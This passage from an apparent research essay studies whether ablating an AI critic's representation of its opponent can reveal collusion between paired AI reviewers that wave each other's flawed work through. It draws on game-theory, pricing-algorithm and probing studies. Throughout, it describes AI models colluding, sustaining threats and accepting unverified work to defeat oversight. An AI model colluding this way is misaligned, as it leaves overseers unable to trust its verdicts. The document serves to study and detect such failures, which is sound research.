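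Buhl and colleagues divide the claim into three parts. First, there must be a pair of models that can reach the equilibrium with realistic computing power. Second, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, which a developer can check by seeing whether gains from further training are shrinking and whether the outputs look reasonable. Third, this local equilibrium must also be an approximate global one. This requires evidence that the models have not left highly rewarded strategies unexplored, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this.

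However, better exploration would not expose the collusion between A and B. When both models play grim trigger, neither can do better by changing only its own policy, so mutual waving is an equilibrium. The safety case addresses this possibility in its second key claim, that the system gives mostly correct answers in any approximate global equilibrium of the game. The game with A and B does not meet that requirement because its rewards favor collusion.

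Now suppose the researcher ablates B's record of A, freezes B, and lets A continue training. Nothing changes at first, but reporting every round now earns A 50, compared with 30 for waving B's work through. A will learn this if it occasionally tries reporting. It will then report every flaw in B's work while B continues to wave A's work through, so half of the oversight is restored. If A never tries reporting, it will keep waving B's work through, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that this behaviour was an artefact rather than the result of a threat.

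If both models train with the ablation in place, neither can punish the other. Each gains by reporting, regardless of what the other does, so training should lead to mutual reporting, again provided that both models explore.

The experiment needs a control in which A trains against an intact, frozen B. If B punishes betrayal, A should keep waving in the control and start reporting only against the ablated B. Without the control, the researcher could attribute to the ablation a change that further training would have caused anyway. Weis and colleagues, for example, froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponent during a game, then trained a new agent against it. Although they removed nothing from the frozen agent, the new agent learned to exploit its adaptability, pushing it into unfair cooperation and taking a larger share of the reward.

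Their main experiment closely resembles the test but takes place during training. They used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that also give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, and each game lasted 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple agents that followed randomly chosen fixed rules. It wasn't told which kind it faced, so it had to infer this from the moves. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Training ended in mutual defection when the experimenters instead identified the opponent at the start of each game, and also when they removed the fixed-rule agents.

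So in this setting, cooperation depended on training conditions that required agents to infer who they were playing. But the experiment removed the need for that inference by identifying the opponent, and did not remove a representation of the opponent. The result therefore doesn't show that ablating the opponent representation in a trained agent would end its cooperation. It would be worth repeating any such ablation test several times, because results varied between runs in a further experiment, in which two exploitative agents trained against each other. With one of the two learning algorithms, the agents initially moved towards cooperation, but some runs later collapsed into defection.

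Sivachandran and Paleja came closer to removing the dependence itself. They trained pricing agents with a penalty for responding differently after a competitor cut prices, measuring the difference by total variation distance. Without intervention, collusion averaged 0.88 on an index where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is full collusion. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. They prove that a strong enough penalty rules out equilibria sustained by punishment, but both agents can still settle on charging the monopoly price whatever the other does.

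To deal with this, they added artificial experiences in which an agent undercuts its competitor and suffers no retaliation. These had little effect alone, but combining them with the penalty brought the index down to 0.003. The same problem could arise with A and B, because A would still have to discover that betrayal is profitable once B can't punish it.

### Cases that break the simple test

Collusion can continue after the threat that produced it is gone. Under grim trigger, B never punishes A as long as A keeps waving everything through. Further training then does little to preserve B's disposition to punish, and B could come to wave everything through unconditionally. Neither an ablation nor a forced report would then change B's verdicts.

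*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) gives some evidence that language models can keep up such a habit. Pairs of agents checked each other's analyses of Python functions. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the message limit was too low to send one. Rewards still favoured acceptance, and many pairs began to accept unverified work. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions. After a notice that rewards had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted each other's work in 56% of episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in 100% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97%.

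Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent after the rewards stopped. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts across the three models. Telling the remaining agent about the replacement made no difference with GPT-6-Luna, so its behaviour did not seem to depend on who its partner was. But two of the three models accepted unverified work less often than they had with their former partners, so the other agent's conduct still had some influence.

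This resembles the habit case, with two differences. The habit was in the agents' saved history, and erasing that history ended the collusion in every pair. A habit stored in a model's weights would be harder to remove. Accepting was also usually rewarded regardless of the partner's verdict, so the agents had no incentive to betray each other, as A and B do. Cahyono shows that a shared failure can continue after its incentive is gone, but does not show that the failure began with a threat.

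Copies are also difficult because, if B is a copy of A, A's own policy already represents how B behaves, so A may not need a separate representation. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that work this way. Each agent runs its own network from the other player's position and searches for the goal that would best explain that player's moves. The method adds no parameters for modelling the opponent. A researcher could ablate the agent's estimate of the other player's hidden goal. But the agent predicts the other player's moves with its own policy, and removing that policy would leave it unable to choose its own moves.

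In the game between A and B, both models have the same known rewards, so neither has to estimate a hidden goal. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows how little such copies might need to know about each other to cooperate. Two copies of a simple learning program can arrive at a cooperative policy called Pavlov, even if both start by always defecting. Pavlov cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move, and defects otherwise. It needs a record of the last round, but no model of how the other program chooses. The proof relies on self-play, although experiments with separate learners also usually produce cooperation.

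Buhl and colleagues identify a related weakness in their own safety case. Copies of a model might coordinate even if a developer resets them and keeps them apart, because they share the same underlying system. Ablating a separate representation of the opponent would not prevent this, but replacing one copy with a different model might, if the remaining copy could detect the difference.

An artefact can also contain an accurate representation of the opponent that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose A and B have both drifted into approving any work from anyone. B's activations might still identify A by its writing style, and a probe could easily detect this. But neither ablating that information nor forcing A to report would change B's verdicts.

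Raileanu and colleagues report something similar in a game where two players collected coloured coins. Coins in either player's assigned colour raised the shared reward, and coins in the third colour lowered it. Two types of agent learned to predict which of five moves the other player would make next, and were right about half the time. Yet they collected the other player's colour no more often than the third colour. An agent can predict a move without knowing the player's goal, so the information may not have been in a usable form. Still, a probe for the opponent's next move could have succeeded in agents that gained nothing from the prediction.

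This kind of artefact gives the same results as a habit that began as a strategy. Tests on the final models can't tell the two apart, but forcing reports at earlier checkpoints might, because B may have punished reports then. The difference matters if the developer plans to train a new pair under the same rewards, because that pair could learn to collude through threats again.

Finally, honest play can depend on a model of the opponent. Buhl and colleagues expect good debaters to choose their arguments by anticipating how a debate will unfold. In a competitive game, Raileanu and colleagues found that agents that inferred their opponent's goal won about 75–80% of games against agents that did not, and lost about 15–20%. The weaker agents never had this ability, so the result does not measure the effect of ablating it. But it makes it likely that an honest reviewer would do its job worse if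 its model of its opponent were ablated.

Threats can even sustain good oversight. Suppose careful reviewing takes effort, and each model gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 5. The calculations are the same as before, but grim trigger now keeps both models careful. Removing their records of each other and continuing to train them would encourage both to become careless. Researchers therefore need to measure whether an ablation makes the models catch more or fewer real flaws.

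The table gives the expected results when a researcher ablates B's representation of A, assuming that mean ablation removes every copy of any separate representation and that A explores enough to find a better strategy. Under the simple test, any change after a frozen ablation counts as collusion, and no change counts as an artefact.

| Case | Ablation alone, both models frozen | Ablation plus a forced deviation by A | Ablation with B frozen and A still training | Verdict of the simple test |
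|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion sustained by a threat | No change | B keeps waving; an intact B would punish | A learns to report; against an intact B it would keep waving | Artefact: wrong |
| Habit that began as a strategy | No change | B keeps waving, as it would if intact | A learns to report, as it would against an intact B | Artefact: right about the present, wrong about the origin |
| Collusion between copies that use their own policy to predict each other | No change | B responds much as it would if intact | A learns much the same as it would against an intact B | Artefact: wrong |
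| Artefact with an unused representation | No change | B keeps waving, as it would if intact | A learns to report, as it would against an intact B | Artefact: right |
| Honest play that anticipates the opponent | B catches fewer real flaws | B adapts less well than it would if intact | A learns to exploit B's weaker objections | Collusion: wrong |

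## Evidence from agents trained to play games

Ablating a model's representation of its opponent only makes sense if the model has such a representation. Researchers can check this most easily in small agents trained from scratch on a single game, because they control every opponent the agent trains against. They can train one agent with many partners and another with only one, then compare what they can decode from each with a probe.

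### Whether opponent representations arise unprompted

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, using Overcooked-AI, a cooperative game in which two players share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for serving soup. Their agent was a recurrent network with a hidden state, a vector of 128 numbers that it updated after every observation. Any information the network retained about its partner had to be in that vector. The network had no component for modelling its partner and no reward for predicting the partner's actions.

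Each partner could do two jobs, filling the pot and serving the soup, and had to wait a set number of time steps between actions. The wait differed by job, so a partner might be quick at filling the pot and slow at serving. The agent couldn't see these waiting times, but it had an extra action that set which job its partner worked on. To serve as much soup as possible, the agent had to work out what its partner was good at.

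Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents under three conditions. One agent met a wide range of partners and could assign their jobs, another trained with a single partner, and a third met the full range but had no control over what they did. The researchers then ran each agent with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, twenty times per pairing, and fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's average hidden state up to that point.

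At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe fitted to random vectors. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions. It was highest for the agent that had met many partners and could direct them, and lowest for the agent that had no influence.

The single-partner agent had only ever met one partner, so training gave it no reason to distinguish fast partners from slow ones. Surprisingly, its hidden states still revealed more about partner speed than those of the agent without influence, which had met the whole range. Some of the information the probe reads is probably there just because the agent watches its partner move and remembers part of what it sees. A probe on an oversight critic could pick up the same kind of passively stored information. A better sign of real tracking would be how far the probe's accuracy exceeds its accuracy on a similar model that never had any reason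 to track its opponent.

The ranking of the three conditions is more reliable than the accuracies themselves. The probe was fitted on sixteen of each partner's twenty runs and tested on the other four, so all 46 partners appear in both sets and a probe could do well just by identifying the partner. The agent's own choices may also help the probe. If an agent assigned its partner to serving, it probably did so because that partner serves quickly, so a record of the assignment also indicates the speed. The agent without influence never makes this choice, which could account for part of the gap in accuracy.

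The agents' behaviour makes it more plausible that they use the information. The agent trained with many partners earned more with unfamiliar partners than the single-partner agent did, and its partners spent more of their time on the job they were faster at. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one with the opposite strengths. The agent reassigned the jobs, and output recovered. Its hidden states also moved to roughly where they would have been if the new partner had been there from the start.

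However, this study decodes hidden states but does not ablate them, so it doesn't show whether the agent would assign the wrong jobs without the information about speed. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which an agent starts a game with the final hidden state from an earlier game, to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Starting it with the hidden state from a game with a different partner would be closer to the test considered here. If the agent relies on that state, it should at first give its new partner the wrong job.

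The agent's own speed also mattered. A faster agent could do well enough alone, so it settled on a policy that didn't depend on its partner's abilities, while a slower one struggled to learn the game at all. The researchers chose a speed in between, so the study shows that partner representations can arise unprompted but not how often they do. By analogy, a critic that can catch every error by checking the algebra would gain little from modeling the generator. A critic that argues with the generator over many turns, and can affect what it says next, would gain more.

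*SkyNet* (2026) fitted probes to the internal vectors of agents playing a card game, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. It measured success by R², the share of the variation a probe explains, where zero is no better than always guessing the average. For the total value of the opponent's hidden cards, R² was not above zero for the ordinary agent but reached 0.168 for an agent trained with additional prediction tasks. The game therefore contained some usable information about the hidden cards that the ordinary agent had not kept in linear form. Hidden cards are a fact about the opponent's position, and a probe for how the opponent plays might have done better.

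### Player skill in a chess model

In an earlier study, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models only on chess, using 16 million games played by humans on the website Lichess. The models read each game as a string of moves and learned to predict the next character. They were not explicitly trained to estimate how good the players were.

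Karvonen then fitted linear probes to tell whether the player with the white pieces had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the larger model was right 90.5% of the time. The best probe on a network of the same size with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so a probe can learn a fair amount about a player's strength from the moves without training the network. The gap was smaller when probes predicted the exact rating, with an average error of 150 points for the trained model and 215 for the random one. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so guesses near the average were often close.

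To test whether the estimate of skill affects play, Karvonen added a "skill" direction to the model's activations or subtracted it. One way of finding this direction was to take the average activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtract those from 2,000 games by weak players. The larger model then played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level:

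| Starting position | Win rate, no change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The falls in win rate may be partly due to the intervention damaging the model. Karvonen found that over 98% of moves were still legal, but a damaged model could play legal moves badly. Damage is a harder explanation to apply to the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the game looks like one between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves, and adding the skill direction counteracts this.

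In a related intervention, Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal representation of the board. The model's moves were then legal on the board without that piece 92% of the time, compared with about 41% when the activations were not edited. But in one example, deleting a pawn also made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct, which suggests that it is hard to edit only one thing.

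The skill experiment steers the strength of the model's own moves, so it doesn't show that the model plays differently against strong and weak opponents. To test that, a researcher would have to change the model's estimate of Black's skill while the model plays White, and see whether it takes more risks when it represents Black as weak.

### Telling an agent who its opponent is

Unlike any of these experiments, the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Weis and colleagues has an equilibrium that could break. When the experimenters identified the opponent at the start of each game, training ended in mutual defection instead of cooperation.

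Half of each agent's games were against fixed-rule opponents. Each of these opponents was defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The experimenters gave the agent the complete rule when it faced a fixed-rule opponent, but only a row of zeros, which served as a label, when it faced another learning agent. So the agents that stopped cooperating knew the exact policies of their fixed-rule opponents, and knew when they were facing another learning agent.

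Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that has to work out what its opponent is like during the game must let its play depend on the opponent's moves. Another agent can exploit that by choosing moves that push the first agent into cooperating on unfair terms. An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has nothing to exploit. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training reinforces the result. To test this, the researchers took two agents that had already learned to extort and trained them against each other. At least at first, cooperation increased both within games and over the course of training.

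The agents also defected when the experimenters removed the fixed-rule opponents. That comparison is less controlled because the experimenters also changed one type of agent's pretraining data from games between fixed-rule players to random moves. Supplying the opponent's identity changed less of the setup and gave the same result with both learning algorithms.

The agents that cooperated had only the history of their opponent's moves and no label for the opponent. This is a reason to look separately for the model's representations of its opponent's identity and policy when choosing what to ablate.

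The varied pool of opponents that Irving and colleagues suggested for debate could also encourage collusion in some other settings. In this prisoner's dilemma, the varied pool made cooperation possible. Debaters have nothing to gain by cooperating because their rewards are zero-sum. But where a generator and critic can both gain from lax checking, a varied pool might teach them the kind of inference that collusion requires. This extrapolates from a game with two moves, and it would be worth testing before anyone relies on a pool to prevent collusion.

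### Pricing programs and their rivals

Research on pricing software starts from an equilibrium that training has already reached, and then disturbs it. In the design that Calvano and colleagues made standard in 2020, each program keeps a table of how much profit it can expect from each price, given the prices both firms charged in the last round. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, used the same approach with 20 possible prices. That makes 400 combinations of last-round prices and 8,000 entries in each table. After every round, the program updates one entry:

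new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + δ × best value available next round)

As before, δ sets how much future rewards count. The program sees only the last price its rival charged.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found average scores of 0.70 to 0.87 after training, depending on the firms' costs, on an index where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means full collusion. The agents responded to a forced price cut with the same retaliation and gradual return that Calvano and colleagues had seen, which Eschenbaum and colleagues took as evidence of real collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment with forced price increases shows that this reaction alone can't establish that the agents really colluded.

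Changing the rival was more revealing. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of programs in identical markets, with only the random seed differing between pairs. They then stopped the learning and matched programs from different pairs, all of which had learned to keep profits high. Against an unfamiliar rival, average profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there however long the programs played. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index fell by 72% on average. Only further learning restored high profits, and that took a long time. The original training had taken over two million rounds on average.

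The cause was overfitting to the training rival. Even pairs that had settled on the same prices had learned different ways of punishing a price cut, so a program's responses made little sense with a different rival.

The program has no separate variable that identifies its rival, because the whole table has adapted to that rival, so an ablation would have little to remove. If a language model's weights had adapted to its training partner in a similar way, a researcher could erase every linear trace of the partner from the activations without changing the adaptation. Replacing the partner would reveal the adaptation but would not show whether it amounts to collusion.

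Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained new programs whose only input was their own last price. In markets with higher costs, these programs still learned to earn high profits, and they now kept earning them against unfamiliar rivals. The researchers call this robust collusion, but it isn't strategic collusion in the sense used here, because a program that can't observe its rival's price can't respond to a price cut.

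These results show that an ablation kept in place during training can hide what the original programs depended on. Programs trained with the rival's price hidden produced much the same market outcome as the originals, but the swap shows that the originals did depend on that price. The programs trained without it had learned another way to reach high profits. Similarly, a pair of models trained with their opponent representations removed could end up with the same oversight failure for a different reason.

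Some of the high prices may come from poor exploration, as the economists Abada and Lambin have argued. In the settings that Eschenbaum and colleagues used, a program picks a random price in round t with probability e^(−0.000004t), which is 1.8% after a million rounds and about 0.03% after two million. Over a whole run, a program makes roughly 250,000 random choices, an average of about 31 for each entry in its table. But half of them fall in the first 173,000 rounds, when the rival is also choosing at random more than half the time. The program therefore gets most of its experience of price cuts against a rival that hasn't settled on a strategy, and may never learn what a cut would earn once the rival has settled.

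The range of available prices can also make programs look more collusive than they are. In the markets with the lowest costs, nearly every available price was above the competitive level, so two programs choosing at random would earn more than two competing ones. Eschenbaum and colleagues say high profits in those markets are not very surprising. Researchers studying an oversight pair could make the same check by measuring the reward two models would earn by giving random verdicts.

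### Removing a built-in opponent model

Some game agents have a separate component for modelling opponents, so researchers can remove it to test its effect. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent called HOP that infers the other players' goals, predicts their moves from those goals, and plans its own moves by simulating the game ahead. HOP revises its beliefs about the other players' goals after each move and carries beliefs over from one game to the next.

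The researchers tested versions of HOP without one of these updates in a game with four hunters. A stag is worth 10 points, but at least two players must hunt it together and share the reward. A hare is worth one point and a player can catch it alone. Removing either update made no significant difference when HOP agents played copies of themselves, but both updates mattered with unfamiliar players. Agents that carried nothing over between games did badly against players who always had the same goal, because they had to work out that goal again in every game. Agents that never revised their beliefs during a game did badly against players whose goals varied.

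The dependence appears only when the other player does something new, as with the two reviewers who always approve each other's work. The agents may also have had two ways to get the same information. An agent that can't update during a game can rely on what its copies did in earlier games, and one that keeps nothing from earlier games can learn its copies' goal from their first few moves.

HOP's performance did seem to depend on some of this information. Huang and colleagues also replaced the whole component with a network that predicted the other players' moves directly, without inferring their goals, and this version did worse even in self-play. But the replacement still predicted the other players, in a cruder way, so the result doesn't show what would happen without any prediction.

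An opponent model can also help an agent learn without helping it play. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), due to appear at a conference in May 2027, studies two players racing to collect food on a small grid where fog hides everything beyond a certain distance. The paper's agent has a component that watches the opponent and produces a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. The rest of the network receives this heatmap along with what the agent can see. A plain agent has the same design without the heatmap.

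After training, Petran and Edelkamp set the heatmap to zero and let the agent play on without retraining. The effect depended on how hard the training had been. They made it harder or easier by having the agent learn from the reward one step ahead or from the next three. Delayed rewards are more difficult to learn from with one-step training, and plain agents often failed. These are four of the 18 settings they tested:

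| Setting | Food collected | Food collected, heatmap zeroed | Lead over plain agent | Lead, heatmap zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse map, thick fog, three-step training | 3.33 | 2.23 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Sparse map, thin fog, one-step training | 3.17 | 2.50 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Sparse map, thick fog, one-step training, opponent that tracks the agent | 2.10 | 2.10 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Dense map, thick fog, one-step training | 2.18 | 2.13 | +0.57 | +0.53 |

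On the sparse map, three-step training generally worked well for agents with and without an opponent model. Zeroing the heatmap then removed the whole advantage of having an opponent model in five of six settings, so the agent was using the heatmap to play. With one-step training, some of the advantage remained in all six. On the dense map in thick fog, almost all of it remained, so the finished agent hardly used the opponent model. The opponent model had helped by making training more stable. All six plain agents finished with less than 2.0 items, where an even split would give them 2.5, while no agent with an opponent model finished below 2.03.

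A researcher who had only the finished agent from the dense map might zero the heatmap, see the score change from 2.18 to 2.13, and conclude that opponent modelling had nothing to do with the agent's success. She would be right about how the agent plays now, but she would miss that opponent modelling helped it learn to play that way. She could make the same mistake about collusion that began as a strategy and became a habit.

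Keeping the ablation in place throughout training would address this, but the results would be harder to interpret. If the pair no longer settles into the failure, the cause could be that it can no longer collude, or that training has become unstable and the models have learned very little. The researcher would have to check that the models still learn to solve problems and find errors about as well as they do without the ablation.

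These results have several limitations. Petran and Edelkamp trained only three agents per configuration and left one failed plain agent out of some comparisons, including the third row of the table. The opponents followed scripted rules, so there was no equilibrium between two learners to disrupt. The experiments also don't show whether the stability came from predicting the opponent or just from receiving a summary of past observations, which the plain agent lacked.

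Zeroing the heatmap was also a crude ablation. In the first row of the table, it left the agent almost half an item worse off than an agent that never had an opponent model, perhaps because the network had never learned to play with an empty heatmap. Replacing the heatmap with one from a different game would have been safer.

### What carries over to language models

These agents learned everything from one game, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people argue, concede and retaliate before oversight training begins. Karvonen's chess models are the closest comparison, because they learned to represent players' skill just by predicting text. A language model may therefore represent its opponent even when doing so doesn't help with the oversight task. The pressure that Mon-Williams and colleagues identified might then affect whether the model uses this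 representation more than whether it has one.

Petran and Edelkamp found something similar. When they trained the opponent model and the rest of the network together from scratch, the early heatmaps were close to noise. The network learned to ignore them and rarely started using them again, even after they became informative. Training the opponent model first solved this. A pretrained language model can already predict other agents, so oversight training could use those predictions from the start.

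Ablation will be harder in a language model because the model can attend to its opponent's words at every layer. A recurrent agent has to keep its memory of its partner in its hidden state, and the foraging agent's heatmap enters the network at a single point. A language model's repeated access to its opponent's words also makes it harder to tell what the model has computed for itself. In repeated games played by language models, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that a linear predictor given only the observable features of the game recovered the opponent's strategy almost as well as a probe on the model's hidden states.

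The collapse of collusion among re-paired pricing programs may not carry over to language models either. A program that uses a table learns each entry separately, so what it learns about one rival's prices is of little use with another. A language model can generalise from one generator to others that write in a similar way. If a colluding critic keeps approving flawed work after its generator is swapped, it may have recognised a familiar kind of opponent, and the researcher would need to try generators from other developers.

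Poor exploration is likely to be a bigger problem for language models. The pricing programs had only 20 prices to choose from, yet they got most of their experience of price cuts before their rivals' behavior had stabilized. A critic can choose from an enormous number of objections. If it has learned to approve everything, it may almost never produce the detailed objection during training that would earn a higher reward. It could then keep approving flawed work even if no generator would retaliate.

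## Evidence from language models playing games

A language model playing a repeated game can see its opponent's past moves, so it could estimate what kind of player it faces. Several recent studies tested whether models' activations contain such an estimate during play, and whether changing it changes the next move. Most of their interventions steer activations instead of ablating them, and some target the model's own inclination to cooperate instead of its representation of the opponent. These two targets are easy to confuse in an oversight pair. Removing a critic's general agreeableness could end its lax grading even if it would have been just as lax with anyone, and the researcher might then wrongly report that she had stopped collusion.

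### What the models represent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, is the most thorough of these studies. It tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games. In the simplest, a matrix game, the model and its opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a table of random payoffs determines what they earn. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, whatever the model does. The second game is a simple form of poker with three players, twenty numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. In the third, The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to hide this. In the poker game and The Chameleon, all the players are copies of the language model.

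Sobotka and colleagues saved each model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it chose its action. From these activations they predicted five hidden facts: the opponent's probability of choosing A, the Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. They also asked each model for the same facts in plain language. The predictions from the activations were more accurate than the model's own answers for every fact except the secret word. For that fact, they measured how closely the activations matched the model's stored vectors for the candidate words instead of training a probe.

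A critic that can't describe how a generator will respond may therefore still contain a usable estimate of that response, so asking the critic can't replace probing it. However, the comparison gives the probe an advantage, because in the matrix games the probe learned from 2,600 labelled examples while the model had to answer without practice.

As the previous section mentioned, a linear predictor given only the moves and payoffs recovered the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. This is expected because the strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose A. The opponent's *type* is a better test. The prompt in these games describes two types of player, for example one that chooses A 28% of the time and one that chooses it 63% of the time, and the model has to work out from the history which one it faces. The predictor given only the raw information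 identified the type no better than chance, while the probe on Llama's activations did much better.

As with the colours of the Othello discs, the answer depends on a combination of facts, here the past moves and which type prefers A, so Llama must have done some of the comparison itself. The researchers ran this check only on Llama, and the prompt had described the two types. A critic in an oversight pair would have to come up with the types on its own.

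The estimates also got worse in more complicated versions of the game. With the larger models, probes identified the type with over 75% accuracy in the version above (chance is 50%). In a second version, each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In a third, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type should play before comparing that with the history. Accuracy then levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. A small neural network used as a probe showed the same decline, so the cause wasn't simply the linear probe missing an estimate stored in a more complicated form. A generator that concedes on arithmetic but fights over definitions is like a type that plays differently in blue and red rounds. A probe for that pattern might fail even in a critic that tracks simpler facts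 about the generator well.

After 15 rounds, probes learned to read the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's activations much faster than the moves in the middle. The estimate of the opponent's type also became less responsive to new moves. In the example above, each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, so one such move should lower that type's probability from 50% to 31%. Sobotka and colleagues compared these ideal changes with the changes they decoded. In Llama's early rounds, the decoded changes were about the right size. By round 10 of the matrix game, the correlation between decoded and ideal changes had fallen to less than half its initial value, and later changes were too small.

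An experimenter should therefore make the generator break its pattern at several different points in the exchange before concluding that the critic's behavior doesn't depend on its opponent's. Late in a long exchange, the critic may not react to a break because its estimate has almost stopped changing, whereas the same break near the start might have produced a clear response.

High probe accuracy can also be nearly meaningless. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied Llama-3-8B in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game between reviewers A and B. They wrote 100 prompts with invented histories, half with an opponent that had always defected and half with one that had always cooperated. A probe distinguished the two kinds of history perfectly at every layer. Counting words would also have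 distinguished them, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that the two sets were separable by construction. They didn't test whether the model tracks an opponent whose behaviour varies.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could not fit a probe to predict whether the model was about to play the equilibrium action, because the model favoured Defect on all 100 prompts, which gave every example the same label. They also withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper after tracing it to data pooled from two versions of their code.

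### Whether play depends on the estimate

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models use their estimates by steering the models' activations. They added a multiple of the probe's weights, which should push the model towards a different view of how its opponent plays. They then compared the model's choices with those it made when the opponent actually played that way. In the matrix game, steering moved the choices closer to this target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. It had no reliable effect on gpt-oss in poker or on any model in The Chameleon. The Chameleon result is only weak evidence that the models don't use their estimates, because the steering direction came from the stored word vectors rather than a trained probe.

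This intervention targets the opponent representation. The steering direction came from the opponent's strategy, and since the payoffs were random, a general push towards cooperation couldn't explain the result. But imitation might explain part of it. A history full of A's could make a model more likely to write "A", and steering could reproduce that effect without any strategic reasoning.

The models also earned less than their estimates would have allowed. Suppose a model earns 2 for playing A against A and 9 for playing A against B, while playing B earns 6 and 3. If its activations imply that the opponent will choose A 70% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

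Play A: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1

Play B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1

A model that plays B 60% of the time averages 4.7, so it would gain 0.4 by always playing B. Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 games and found that always choosing the better reply to the decoded estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of them. Even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would count as gaining, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded estimate would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

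Part of the explanation is Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was called B. Llama still preferred A when the experimenters listed B first. A critic could have a similar preference for the word "pass", which would look like leniency towards its opponent. Swapping the labels is an easy way to test for this.

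The most problematic result for the ablation test comes from the version of the game in which the opponent types differed only in their payoffs. Probes had the most trouble identifying the opponent's type in this version, yet Llama chose the best reply to the true type 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, both higher than in the other two versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have worked directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without first identifying the opponent's type. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since the three prompts also differed in how much information they gave about the candidate strategies. If it is correct, a model's play can depend on its opponent without the model forming a representation of the opponent's type that a researcher could remove.

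A null result from an ablation is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a researcher removed Llama's estimate of its opponent's strategy and its play hardly changed. Llama might have been making little use of the estimate. Sobotka and colleagues also raise the possibility that the probe's direction is only one part of a richer representation that guides the choice, in which case the ablation would leave the rest intact. Neither explanation would make the model's behaviour an artefact of training. The researcher needs a task in which the same model clearly adapts to its opponent and the same ablation stops it from adapting before she runs the ablation in an oversight pair. If the ablation has no effect on that task either, she can't conclude anything from its failure to change a critic's verdicts.

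The study gives some guidance on where to try an ablation. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's own next action became easier to decode between layers 35 and 40. An ablation between those points would come after the model had computed the type and before it had selected a move. The timing is only a correlation, and nobody has yet tested it by removing the model's estimate of the opponent's type.

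Stronger models may use their estimates better. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't see the activations of closed models, so they compared each model's play with its stated estimate of the opponent. For GPT-5.4 mini, always choosing the best reply to that estimate would have raised the expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, showed little of the preference for particular letters. Claude's reasoning often included an explicit estimate of the opponent's strategy. Such written estimates complicate ablation, because a model can read an estimate back from its own text after a researcher has erased it from the activations. The researcher would have to apply the erasure throughout the written reasoning and check that the estimate had also disappeared from the text.

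### Expectations and dispositions

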